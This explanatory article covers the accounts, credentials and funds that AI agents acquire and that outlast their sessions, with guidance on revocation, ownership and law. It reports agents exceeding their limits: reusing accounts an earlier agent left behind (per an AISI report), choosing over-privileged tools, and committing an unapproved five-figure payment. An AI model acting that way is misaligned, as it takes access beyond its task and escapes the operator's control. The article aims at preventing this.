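# Accounts, credentials and funds that AI agents acquire and that outlast the task

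## What an agent can acquire and why it remains

An AI agent is a language model that has been given tools and an objective and chooses its own actions. Many of the tasks people give agents require things that only another company can supply, such as an account with a web host, a key to a database or permission to charge a card. Until recently, a human had to fill in the forms to get them. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts and protects websites, dropped that requirement for its own services on 30 April 2026. *Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy* describes a sign-up system, designed with the payments company Stripe, that lets an agent open an account, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and receive a key for publishing software. A human must accept the terms of service and may have to approve some steps, but the agent does the rest. Stripe lists more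 than 60 providers in the scheme, including e-mail and telephone services. By Stripe's count, agents make 70% of the requests for programming resources that come through its command-line tool.

The accounts, credentials and funds that an agent acquires do not disappear when the agent stops. A *session* is one continuous run of an agent, from when it receives an instruction until its process stops. A *lasting resource* is an account, credential, payment permission or sum of money that remains usable after the task for which the agent acquired it. The following invented example shows how an agent can leave several lasting resources behind in an hour of ordinary work.

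### A small website

The owner of a pottery studio asks an agent to build a website with opening hours and a contact address, and to publish it under the studio's name. The owner is the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the agent and gives it its task. The agent writes the pages, opens a hosting account, buys a domain name and moves to a paid hosting plan. It then buys two background photographs from a seller that takes digital money, publishes the site and reports that it has finished. The operator closes the program. Five things remain: the hosting account, an API key, the domain name, a monthly subscription and about four dollars in digital money.

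An *account* is a service's record of who a customer is, what they have bought and may do, and how they pay. In the Cloudflare system, Stripe vouches for the signed-in user's identity, and Cloudflare opens an account for that user if none exists. The record then stays in Cloudflare's database.

To publish anything, the agent must prove to the host that it may do so. A *credential* is any secret that proves a right of access, such as a password or a private key. An *API key* is a credential in the form of a string of characters that lets a program use a service through its application programming interface (API), the part of the service that other programs use. An API key often stays valid until someone cancels it. Cloudflare calls its own keys "API tokens", and according to its *Restrict tokens*, they do not expire unless the customer sets an end date.

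If the studio had already been a Cloudflare customer, the agent would instead have gained access through OAuth, a standard that lets an account's owner authorize a program to use the account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines two credentials for this. An *access token*, which the program presents with each request, is granted for limited purposes and usually for a limited time by the *issuer*, the service that creates the token and can cancel it. A *refresh token* lasts longer, and the program can send it to the issuer to get a new access token when the old one expires. Anyone checking what an agent has left behind should look for both, because even if the access token expires in an hour, a refresh token stored beside it can keep the access going long afterwards.

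The domain name is the address that visitors type. The customer registers it through a company called a registrar for a fixed term, commonly a year or more, rather than buying it outright. Many registrars renew the name automatically and charge for it unless the customer turns renewal off.

The subscription is a standing arrangement for the host to collect a monthly payment. The agent never handles the studio's card number. Stripe gives the host a payment token, a string that the host can charge in place of the card number. By default, Stripe limits the agent's spending with any one provider to $100 a month.

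Digital money differs from the other four because there may be no company that keeps a customer record for it. A shared ledger lists the balances, and whoever has the private key for a balance can move the money. A *wallet* is software or an account that holds these keys. In the example, the agent created a wallet on the studio's computer, the owner sent ten dollars to it, and the photographs cost six.

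### Why stopping the process changes nothing at the issuer

When the operator closes the program, the computer ends the process and frees its memory, but it does not notify the host. The host's computers deal only with the requests that arrive. Hardt's standard describes a typical sequence, in which a program presents a token and the server serves the request if the token is valid. The server does not check whether the process that first received the token is still running. An ordinary API key works the same way, so another program with a copy of the key gets the same access.

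To cancel a token before it expires, someone has to tell the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised the message for doing so. The program sends the token to a dedicated address at the issuer, which invalidates it and, depending on its policy, cancels related tokens as well. The standard was designed for ordinary applications that people log out of or uninstall. Its aims were to prevent the "abuse of abandoned tokens" and to spare users from having valid grants of access that they did not know about. Both problems also arise with agents, and an agent that crashes, or that its operator kills partway through a job, cannot send the message.

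The other resources remain without any program presenting a secret. The host starts each monthly charge itself, the domain registration runs to the end of its term, and the four dollars stay in the ledger.

Losing the secret does not cancel the resource either. If the agent's memory held the only copy of the API key, nobody could use the key after the process stopped, though the host would still accept it. The same loss would be worse for the wallet, because the money would remain in the ledger and nobody could move it. In practice, copies tend to survive. Stripe's tool saves credentials in Stripe's own store, in an encrypted file inside the project folder and in a plain-text file next to it. Stripe warns that when the user removes a service, the tool does not delete credentials it has already written to those files.

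Part of the trouble is that an agent may be much shorter-lived than the account it uses. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' consent to the rules of the services they use, contrasts human users, who keep an account for years, with agent instances that may exist for minutes or hours. Under the proposal, the record attaches to an identity that belongs to the person or organisation behind the agent, and the next instance with that identity inherits it. This provides continuity, but it also means that nothing changes for the service when an instance ends. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, distinguishes ending an agent's active session from permanently removing its identity and entitlements. If an attacker has compromised the agent and the operator only ends the session, the paper warns, the agent's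 registration and the trust that other systems place in it may survive as a "dormant but persistent threat".

AI safety researchers care about this because a later session, another agent or an outsider may use a lasting resource. The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests in which later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Switching off the agent does not remove the resource, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) holds whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for "not only halting its execution" but also reversing its effects where necessary.

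### Four questions to ask of any lasting resource

An operator who finds a leftover account or key needs to know whose name it is in, who has the secret, what ends it, and what it can do or buy. In advice to company lawyers after the AISI report, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggested a similar check of whether each machine identity belongs to one system, one purpose, one owner and one period of authorisation. That check doesn't cover who has the secret, which matters because a resource with a clear owner and purpose can still have copies of its key in several places.

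**Whose name is it in?** The name a resource is held in usually determines whose request to close it the issuer will accept. When a customer adds a service through Stripe's tool, Stripe sets it up in the customer's account with the provider. But a key can have a different owner from the account it opens. Cloudflare lets customers create tokens that belong to either an individual user or the account itself, so an operator who checks only one of the two places may miss some.

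Several copies of a credential may exist. The agent had one while it worked, the project folder may contain another, and the provider of the sign-up tool may store a third. A common accident is to save the folder, credentials included, into version control, the shared history that programmers keep of a project's files. Stripe advises customers who do this to replace the credentials immediately and only then clean the history. This order makes sense because deleting the file doesn't disable a copy that someone has already taken.

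A credential can end by *expiry*, automatically at a time fixed in advance, or by *revocation*, when someone cancels it earlier. Many defaults provide neither. Cloudflare's tokens are long-lived unless the customer chooses an end date. PlanetScale, a database company, also makes the date optional, though a customer can set a token to expire after an hour. The link between a provider's account and Stripe lasts until someone removes it. In the opposite case, the agent is still running long after the person who authorised it has logged out. Casper and colleagues want organisations to have a clear policy on whether the credentials then expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval.

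An agent can sometimes do or buy more than the label on a token or spending limit suggests. Cloudflare offers a type of token that creates other tokens, and warns that these can reach any of the user's resources. An operator who finds a token of this type also has to look for the tokens it created. Stripe applies its spending limit to each provider separately, so an agent that signs up with three providers under a $100 limit can run up $300 in charges.

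For the pottery studio the answers look like this:

| Resource | In whose name? | Who has the secret? | What ends it? | What can it do or buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting account | The studio's owner | The owner, through the usual sign-in | Closing the account | Host sites, create keys, order paid services |
| API key | The owner or the account | Anyone with a copy: project files, Stripe's store, the agent while it runs | Revocation, or an end date if someone set one | Publish, change or delete the site, within its permissions |
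| Domain name | The owner, as registrant | Whoever can sign in to the account that manages it | The end of the paid term, unless it renews | Send visitors and e-mail to any server |
| Monthly subscription | The owner, as customer | The host, which has a payment token | Cancellation | Up to $100 a month with that host, by default |
| Digital money | Nobody's; the ledger lists no names | Anyone with a copy of the private key | Spending it or moving it elsewhere | Anything a seller will exchange for four dollars |

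Of these items, the money could cause the smallest loss, even though it looks the most dangerous. The API key cost nothing, but until someone revoked it, a stranger who found it could replace the studio's pages with a fraudulent shop. The amount an agent has spent is therefore a poor guide to what it has left exposed.

### Asked for, needed on the way, or needed by nobody

Some of what an agent acquires needs to outlast the task. The studio asked for a website that people can visit next month, so the domain name and the hosting account have to remain after the session ends. In this case, the sensible precaution is to make sure the owner knows about them and controls them.

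The API key and the wallet are different. Nobody asked for them, but the agent needed the key to publish the site and the wallet to pay the photographer. Their use ended with the task, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists task completion among the events that should trigger revocation, alongside leaked credentials and abnormal behaviour. But an owner who wants an agent to update the opening hours every month has a reason to keep a key, although issuing a new one each time would leave fewer credentials active between updates.

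Other resources served neither the request nor the work. The subscription may be one. If the free hosting plan could have handled a page with a few dozen visitors a day, the paid plan was surplus. A key that controls the whole account is surplus in a less visible way if the agent needed only to publish one site. It breaches the principle of least privilege, by which a program should have only the access that its current job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which 6 of the 11 chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged tool would have sufficed. The test measured the choice of tools, so it gives no rate for surplus accounts or subscriptions, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent will ask for the narrowest key available.

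Some of the surplus involves no choice by the agent. Where keys don't expire by default, an agent that signs up in the ordinary way and does exactly what the operator wanted will still leave working credentials behind. A leftover key alone is therefore weak evidence of *power-seeking*, which means acquiring or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what an assigned task needs and its operator has allowed.

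## Opening an account and settling who owns it

The provider's record at sign-up determines who owns an account. An agent can sign up on behalf of a user whom another company has already identified, open a temporary account for a person to take over, or register by itself, sometimes with its own e-mail address.

### Signing up in a user's name

The pottery studio's agent used Stripe Projects, the command-line tool at the centre of the system that Stripe and Cloudflare designed. Before the agent starts, someone signs in to Stripe on the computer where it will work. The process then has three parts, which Cloudflare calls discovery, authorization and payment.

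For discovery, the agent runs a command that returns a machine-readable catalogue of available services, and it picks those that suit the request. The user may not have heard of any of them. Stripe instructs coding agents to check this catalogue first instead of sending users to sign up by hand, so an operator who installs the tool should expect the agent to open accounts routinely.

Authorization begins when the agent orders something, such as a domain name. Stripe vouches for the user, and Cloudflare looks for an account under the user's e-mail address. If the user already has one, they grant access through OAuth. Otherwise, Cloudflare creates an account and sends a token to Stripe's tool, which stores it where the agent can use it. Cloudflare relies on Stripe's assurance about the user, and the agent proves nothing about itself.

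Stripe sends its payment token along with the order. If the user has no payment method on file, the agent has to stop and ask for one.

Stripe promises that the services end up in accounts "you own", where "you" means whoever signed in to Stripe. Render, one of the hosting companies in the scheme, tells customers that an account created this way belongs to the developer and not to Stripe. The person who signed in may not be the operator. If a freelancer ran the agent for the pottery studio while signed in to their own Stripe account, Cloudflare would open the hosting account for the freelancer and the bills would go to the freelancer's card. The studio would then have to ask the freelancer to hand over its website, even though the agent had followed its instructions exactly. Stripe's status command shows which Stripe account a project uses, so an operator can check before the agent orders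 anything.

Cloudflare wants a human to accept its terms, but Stripe's tool has an option, meant for scripts and agents, that accepts a provider's terms without prompting anyone. Another option answers confirmation questions automatically. With both on, a person can own an account without ever having seen its terms.

Companies other than Stripe can vouch for the user. Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to do so, which means a company that sells a coding agent could open Cloudflare accounts for its own customers. Platforms can also build on Stripe's system. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide to a service still in private preview in November 2026, settles ownership by having the platform open a separate Stripe account for each customer organisation. That account, not the platform's, owns the services, credentials and payment details. A contact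 e-mail address is not enough to establish who the owner is, so Stripe may also ask for a legal name and a date of birth, and may e-mail the owner a one-time code.

Stripe sets stricter rules for agents here than in the command-line tool. A platform must not let a coding agent call the sign-up service directly, and must not take a customer's account number from a model's prompt, presumably because a misled agent could then order services in another customer's name. An authorised user must approve each new connection, service or payment method. The platform can skip the separate Stripe login for some customers, who may then depend on the platform to reach Stripe's records. These customers should make sure they can sign in with the provider directly.

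### Opening an account for someone to claim

All of this needs a person who has already signed in. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque write in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that agents increasingly work in the background with nobody watching, and that an agent that meets a browser login gets stuck and "may choose to deploy elsewhere". Cloudflare therefore wanted a route that didn't need a signed-in person, and announced one in a release note of 19 June 2026, *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments*.

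The agent first tries to publish its software with Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool. If Wrangler finds no credentials, it prints a message suggesting that the agent run the command again with an option for a temporary account. Before Cloudflare creates the account, the agent's computer must do a proof of work, a calculation meant only to take time. In the example in Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, the computer performs 16 million calculations in a row, each starting from the previous result, so nobody can speed up the job by spreading it over many machines. This is little work for one account but a lot for someone who wants a million. Cloudflare also limits how quickly anyone can create accounts this way.

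Cloudflare then returns an account, an API token and a claim link. For 60 minutes the agent can publish, inspect the result and publish again. To keep the account, a person must open the link, sign in to Cloudflare or sign up, and complete the prompts, all within the hour. If nobody finishes the claim, Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it.

This reverses the usual default for lasting resources, where an account keeps running after its operator forgets about it. An operator who forgets about a temporary account loses a website, which for a trial version is usually better than leaving the account running.

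A claim gives the new owner the account along with its published programs and files, and any databases, message queues and certificates that the agent set up within the limits for temporary accounts. The claim does not give the platform that opened the account permanent access to it. To publish again, the agent needs the owner to log in or grant access through OAuth.

Cloudflare does not state in its documentation whether it revokes the agent's temporary token when the new owner claims the account. It sets expiry times for the temporary account and the claim link, and tells platforms to delete their copies of the token and the link by then. Until the expiry time passes, the new owner should assume the old token may still work and check the account for tokens they did not create.

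The claim link needs as much care as a password, because Cloudflare warns that anyone who has it can take ownership. A stranger who found the link in a log or a shared chat could complete the claim first. They would then control the pages at an address that the operator might already have given to customers, and could read whatever the agent had put in the database. Cloudflare's guide describes no way to undo a claim. The operator could publish a new copy elsewhere but would have to ask Cloudflare to deal with the original.

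Such leaks can happen when people share a login on one computer, because Wrangler stores the token and claim link in the current user's settings folder. Cloudflare tells platforms to keep the link out of logs, usage statistics and support records, and to show it only to the intended user. Accepting a link from a stranger is also risky. The recipient would take responsibility for the stranger's programs, and if the old token still worked after the claim, the stranger could keep changing them.

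### Letting the agent register itself

Many websites will open an account for anyone who can receive an e-mail. Stripe's list of providers includes AgentMail, an e-mail service, so an agent can get a mailbox and use it to join other sites. The owners of those sites may never learn who the operator is.

The agent's mailbox matters more than any account registered with it, because sites send password resets there. Whoever controls the mailbox can usually take over those accounts. An operator who closes it before the other accounts may find them very hard to recover. It is safer to give the agent an address on the operator's own domain, which the operator can later redirect to a person.

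WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, published *Agent Registration with Auth.md* on 21 May 2026. It proposes that each service put a file on its website telling agents how to register. A service can accept a signed statement from the company that runs the agent, confirming which user the agent is acting for, much as Cloudflare relies on Stripe. It can also ask the user to confirm the registration, or let an agent start anonymously with limited permissions and receive fuller ones after a person claims it.

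WorkOS's *Agent Registration*, which documents the company's own version, describes the claim step by step. The agent gives the user a link. The user opens it, signs in and sees a short code, then reads the code back to the agent, which submits it to the service. This is safer than a claim link alone, since a thief who opened the link would still have to get the code to the agent. After the claim, each access token identifies both the agent's registration and the user who authorised it, so a service can later find out who was behind a request.

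WorkOS advises services to choose a registration method based on who owns the data. If documents or settings belong to individual users, an agent should have to complete a claim before it can do anything. Anonymous registration suits data that an organisation shares, provided that sensitive operations require a claim first.

#### Moltbook

The largest public trial of agents registering themselves took place on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. According to a screenshot of its homepage published by the programmer Simon Willison, a person sent the agent a link to instructions, the agent signed up and sent back a claim link, and the person posted on Twitter to verify ownership. Kirk (2026) adds in *Agents run amok*, an analysis for the identity company Okta, that Moltbook generated an API key that let the agent post.

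According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents on Moltbook could link to a human operator but did not have to. An agent could therefore hold a working account that no person had claimed.

Moltbook had far more registered agents than human owners or agents that posted. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reported 1.5 million registered agents at the end of January and only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Kirk reported 1.6 million agents on 4 February, and the homepage later showed more than 2.8 million. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that only 20,894 agents had published a post by 2 February, about 1.3% of those registered.

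That paper says most agents were silent because Moltbook created one whenever an owner registered, and many owners never set theirs up. This cannot account for most of the silent agents, because 17,000 owners would have produced about 17,000 agents. Wiz's explanation fits the numbers better. Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration, so a short script could create millions of agents. It also did not check whether an "agent" was an AI. The 1.5 million figure is a count of registrations, so it is a poor measure of how many agents were running.

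The number of owners is uncertain too. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 Twitter accounts that owned agents. Of these, 30.9% had no followers, a sign of throwaway accounts according to the paper, and another 6.7% had names in a pattern typical of automated sign-ups. Some people with no followers are new to Twitter or never post. Still, there were probably fewer people behind the agents than owner accounts.

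Wiz obtained its figures because Moltbook had left its database open. A key in the website's public code gave anyone full access, and the table of agents listed an API key, a claim token and a verification code for each agent. With the API key, a stranger could post as the agent. Moltbook used the secret claim token to assign ownership, so once the tokens were exposed, a person who later claimed an agent might not be its rightful owner.

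Reports differ on how many e-mail addresses leaked. Wiz gave a total of 35,000, while Reuters' *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole* reported that the leak included the addresses of more than 6,000 owners. Wiz also found 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a forthcoming product, so the figures agree if only about 6,000 of the 17,000 owners had an address on file.

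Moltbook secured the table of agents less than two hours after Wiz first made contact and closed the last gap about 90 minutes later. Any key that someone had already copied would have worked until Moltbook replaced it. Most of the 1.5 million keys belonged to agents that had never posted, which makes the leak less harmful than the headline suggests. The exposure of private messages may have been worse, because in some of them agents had sent one another working keys for OpenAI's services in plain text. The fault at Moltbook therefore exposed OpenAI accounts as well.

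### Recovering, closing and choosing

| How the agent gets the account | Who can recover it | Who can close it | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a signed-in user's name | The user, through the provider's sign-in | The user | The account has to last and its owner is known |
| As a temporary account | Anyone with the link before the claim, the new owner afterwards, nobody after deletion | Cloudflare, after 60 minutes; the owner, after a claim | The agent is testing something, or no person is present |
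| With the agent's own e-mail address | Whoever controls the mailbox | Whoever can sign in, or the site | The work needs a separate identity, or the site offers nothing better |

The answers for a signed-in user assume that the user deals directly with the provider. Disconnecting a service from Stripe removes Stripe's stored connection to the provider but does not close the account there. Stripe warns that the provider's resources stay in place and its tokens may remain valid.

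For work meant to last, it is usually best to open the account in a known user's name, because providers already have procedures for recovering and closing such accounts. Kirk draws a similar conclusion from the Moltbook case and recommends that agents receive short-lived access on behalf of a real user. The main reason to prefer a separate email address is to keep the agent out of the owner's mail. An agent that reads confirmation messages in a personal inbox can also read everything else there, including password resets for unrelated accounts.

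### Who owns the account and the money in law

In the United States, only a legal person can own property or make contracts. The term covers people and organisations such as companies, but not software. A company can own an account that an agent runs.

Some states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho barred it in 2022, and in 2024 Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise it. Neither law mentions online accounts or digital money, but software that is not a legal person cannot own them. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, would explicitly bar AI systems from owning any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends on 31 December 2026. Some writers propose changing the law to give AI systems property rights.

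Money in an agent's wallet must belong to someone other than the agent, usually the person or organisation that supplied it. A bank's records name the customer who holds an account, but an operator who wants to show that digital money in a wallet is theirs needs a record of having sent it.

Accepting terms is a separate matter, because a person can be bound by what a tool does. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that in ordinary agency law, one person asks another to act on their behalf and the other consents. Software cannot consent, so an AI agent is not an agent in that legal sense.

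The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, addressed automated contracts well before language models existed. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without an individual's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that AI agents could meet this definition and can probably bind the people who use them. The statute is settled law, but its application to agents that choose their own steps is the group's interpretation.

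The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule but expressly requires that the electronic agent's action be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. A court would still have to decide whose agent it was and whether that person should answer for the act. No revision of UETA appears imminent. In April 2026, the *Study Committees* list of the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts such statutes, included a committee on state governments' use of AI but none on AI agents or UETA.

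The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agree otherwise. If one party could not reasonably have expected its system's action, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party may be unable to rely on the action. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2026) has since discussed consolidating its electronic-commerce texts, partly to help countries with enactment.

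Cloudflare's temporary accounts illustrate these rules. When an agent requests one, Wrangler prints a notice that continuing means accepting Cloudflare's terms. The example prompt in Cloudflare's guide tells the agent not to ask the user any questions, so the agent will probably continue without the user seeing the notice. Under section 14, the lack of human review would not by itself prevent a contract. Cloudflare is stricter with platforms that create temporary accounts for their customers, which must get the user's agreement to the terms before creating the account. Operators who want to avoid later disputes should also get the user's agreement first.

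### When the agent exceeds its instructions or breaks a site's rules

Most of the disputed questions concern acts that the operator did not want. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for how courts should handle harm involving agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities at Davos. The agent finds contacts, writes to them, negotiates, and agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment that the user never approved.

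The paper compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor, sets the goal and leaves the method to the contractor. On this view the user is liable only for methods they controlled or knowingly approved, and a general request for meetings does not authorise a payment of that size. Liability may instead fall on the developer, the supplier of the tools or the company that deployed the agent, if they let it make financial commitments without spending caps or a request for confirmation. A court would look at the instruction, the messages, the approvals and any warnings the user saw.

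This is commentary, and the event organiser, which thought it had a sponsor, would probably sue for the money under the contract. With a human agent, a court could hold the user to the deal if the user had given the organiser reason to believe the agent had authority. It is unclear whether a court would extend that rule to software. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the arbitration organisation AAA-ICDR, lists what an agent agreed to, and on whose authority, among the hard questions still to come.

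The Future of Privacy Forum reads UETA as allowing a person to cancel an automated transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, a right that a company cannot remove in its terms. That gives companies a strong reason to ask for confirmation before a purchase. But the provision deals with a person's own mistake when using the other side's automated system, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10. Whether it also covers a mistake by the person's own agent is much less certain.

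Putting liability on whoever controls the agent can also discourage supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) relays the legal scholar Noam Kolt's concern that if an operator's liability depends on how much control it exercises, it could reduce that liability by supervising less. The contractor comparison is not a good reason for an operator to supervise less, because a record of a specific instruction and a refused or missing approval would probably protect it better than no record. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends action logs partly because they can serve as evidence of what the user authorised.

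A site can normally close an account used to break its terms, whoever was at fault. It is less clear whether the user is in breach when the agent accepted the terms and then broke them without the user's knowledge. A site may also object to an agent that the user has authorized. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon from customers' accounts, with their permission but against Amazon's wishes.

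Some sites try to settle the matter in their terms. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and the site had new terms within days. According to Digital Today, these give AI agents no legal rights and make users fully responsible for what their agents do. AiNews reports that users are also responsible for what their agents fail to do. Such a clause can help Moltbook in a dispute with a user who agreed to it, but it cannot bind outsiders whom an agent harms, and it does little about an agent that no identifiable person has claimed.

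*Law at the Speed of AI* calls an agent of this kind an orphan. Its operator may have died, dissolved as a company, concealed its identity or never existed as a legal person. The paper proposes a permanent digital link between every agent and a legal person who answers for it. No jurisdiction needs that link to deal with an unclaimed Cloudflare account, because Cloudflare deletes the account within an hour. On a site without such a deadline, an orphan's account can stay open with nobody to bill, sue or ask to close it.

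## Giving an agent access that expires and can be revoked

Cloudflare's one-hour limit on unclaimed accounts works even if everyone forgets the account exists. An operator can similarly protect an account it means to keep by giving the agent short-lived credentials that the issuer can cancel. The operator chooses how the agent will prove that it may act before the task starts, and much of the protection depends on that choice.

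### A borrowed password, a fixed key or the agent's own identity

The quickest way to give an agent access is to share a person's password with it or run it on a computer where that person is already signed in. The service then can't tell the agent from the person. If the pottery studio's agent deletes a page, the host's log attributes the deletion to the owner. The agent can do whatever the owner can, and the owner can't shut it out without changing their own password. In *Back to the Future*, a post published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 27 August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo call credential sharing a bad idea "in all contexts" and report that people now commonly do it with agents.

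An agent can also get a password partway through a job. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature for asking the user for information. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that an agent could use it to ask for a login, although the protocol's rules warn against this.

A fixed API key is better in one respect, because the owner can cancel it without locking themselves out, but a leaked copy works as well as the original. Fisher and Galluzzo also object that API keys give broad access. At many services they do, but Cloudflare lets customers limit a key to certain permissions. A key that can only publish one site for one day may well be safer than access granted carelessly through a more modern system.

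The third option is to give the agent its own identity and delegate part of a user's access to it. The service can then record that the agent acted and for whom, and the user can revoke only the agent's access. This takes more work to set up, and the service has to support it. It is easier inside a company, which controls both the agents and many of the systems they use, than on a public website, which has little control over its customers' agents. The FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, is looking at ways to tie an agent's login to its user's identity, but Fisher and Galluzzo say this work is in its early phases.

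Some agents need both their own access and access delegated by a user. South and colleagues, in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, describe agents that alternate between working independently and acting on behalf of a user. With OAuth, a program can ask for a token in its own name, without any user's approval, or for one that carries a user's permission.

### How OAuth delegation works

Suppose the studio already has a website and the owner wants an agent to change the opening hours. With OAuth, the agent gets access in six steps:

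1. The agent's software sends the owner's browser to a page run by the issuer. The request identifies the software and lists the *scopes* it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as "read settings" or "publish pages".
2. The owner signs in and sees the list. Approving it is called *consent*. The password goes only to the issuer, which may grant fewer scopes than the software asked for.
3. The issuer sends the browser back with a code that works once and should expire within ten minutes.
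4. The software exchanges the code for an access token and, often, a refresh token. The issuer normally states how long the access token will last. An hour is common.
5. The agent presents the access token with each request. The host checks that the token is genuine and in date, and that its scopes cover the request.
6. When the hour is up, the host refuses the token. The software sends the refresh token to the issuer and receives a new access token. The owner doesn't have to do anything and may not know it has happened.

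The sixth step is convenient for a calendar app that someone uses every day, but it is a liability for an agent with a 20-minute job. The owner had a particular task in mind when they consented, but the issuer recorded only the software, the user and the scopes. The OAuth standard lets the issuer decide how long tokens last and does not require refresh tokens to expire.

An operator who expects a short job should therefore avoid getting a refresh token. Many issuers supply one only if the software asks for a scope called "offline_access", so leaving that scope out may be enough.

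Scopes can also be too broad. Permission to "publish pages" covers the opening hours page and every other page on the site. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request more specific access, down to a single page if the issuer supports it.

Most access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever presents them. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private key held by the agent's software, which must sign each request. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key, but may get both by copying the whole project folder.

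### Recording whose agent it is

The issuer's records show who approved the access, but someone else may be the right person to decide, three months later, whether the agent still needs it. In an invented example from Bradshaw (2026), *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, a team in a hurry runs a purchasing agent on an existing service account, an account meant for software. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent had long-lived credentials, and no named person was responsible for it.

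Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, part of its system for managing workplace accounts, gives each agent its own record. According to Microsoft's documentation, the record has a sponsor, the person who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether it should keep its access. It can also list owners, who handle technical matters. If the sponsor leaves the company, their manager takes over the role. An administrator can put permissions into a package that expires on a certain date, and the sponsor must request an extension or let them lapse. This end date applies to the access rather than the agent, so an agent that received its permissions in some other way can have a sponsor but no end date.

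SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying programs inside an organisation's systems. An administrator registers a program by describing where it runs. SPIRE, the software that implements the standard, checks that the program matches the description and issues a certificate, which lasts an hour by default. SPIRE renews the certificate for as long as the program keeps running. The administrator can also set an end date for the registration, but the registration has no field for a responsible person, so the organisation has to record that elsewhere.

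Access through a SPIFFE certificate ends soon after the session does. Renewal stops when the program stops, and the last certificate expires within the hour even if nobody cleans up. Few public websites accept these certificates, though, so they wouldn't help the studio's agent with its web host.

ABT Labs proposes linking each agent's record to everything the agent holds. The record would name an owner and list the agent as active, suspended or decommissioned. An agent without a record would get no credentials, and every credential would trace back to a record. The second rule is more useful for leftover credentials, because disabling an agent in Entra doesn't cancel an API key that the agent got from an outside company, and nobody will cancel that key unless someone has recorded it.

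### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper of 5 February, proposed that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The centre would build examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM). SCIM lets one system create, update and remove accounts in others, so an administrator could remove an agent's accounts in ten company systems from one place.

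In the paper, Booth and colleagues left open the hard questions of whether an agent's identity should last only as long as a task or stay fixed, how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. They also limited the first project to agents inside organisations, leaving external agents from untrusted sources for later. To a web host, the studio's agent belongs to that second group.

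*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In one of them, Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, argued that every agent needs a unique identifier within the environment where it runs. In the company's model, the environment receives an identity and a set of permissions just as it receives storage and computing power.

The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments, and Fisher and Galluzzo drew on the same comments for their August post. They think the problems are mostly old ones that agents make worse. Besides shared passwords and long-lived keys, they criticise overly broad permissions, agents that run under a user's local account, and too much reliance on human approval. They mainly recommend that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. They also observe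 that many organisations run short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials should be short-lived too.

A reader commenting on the post raised a problem that expiry doesn't solve. A service checks authorisation at one moment, but the agent may then switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different route to its goal. Its tokens can all be valid even when it is no longer doing what the user wanted. Shorter token lifetimes limit how long this can continue, but an agent can still do a lot in an hour.

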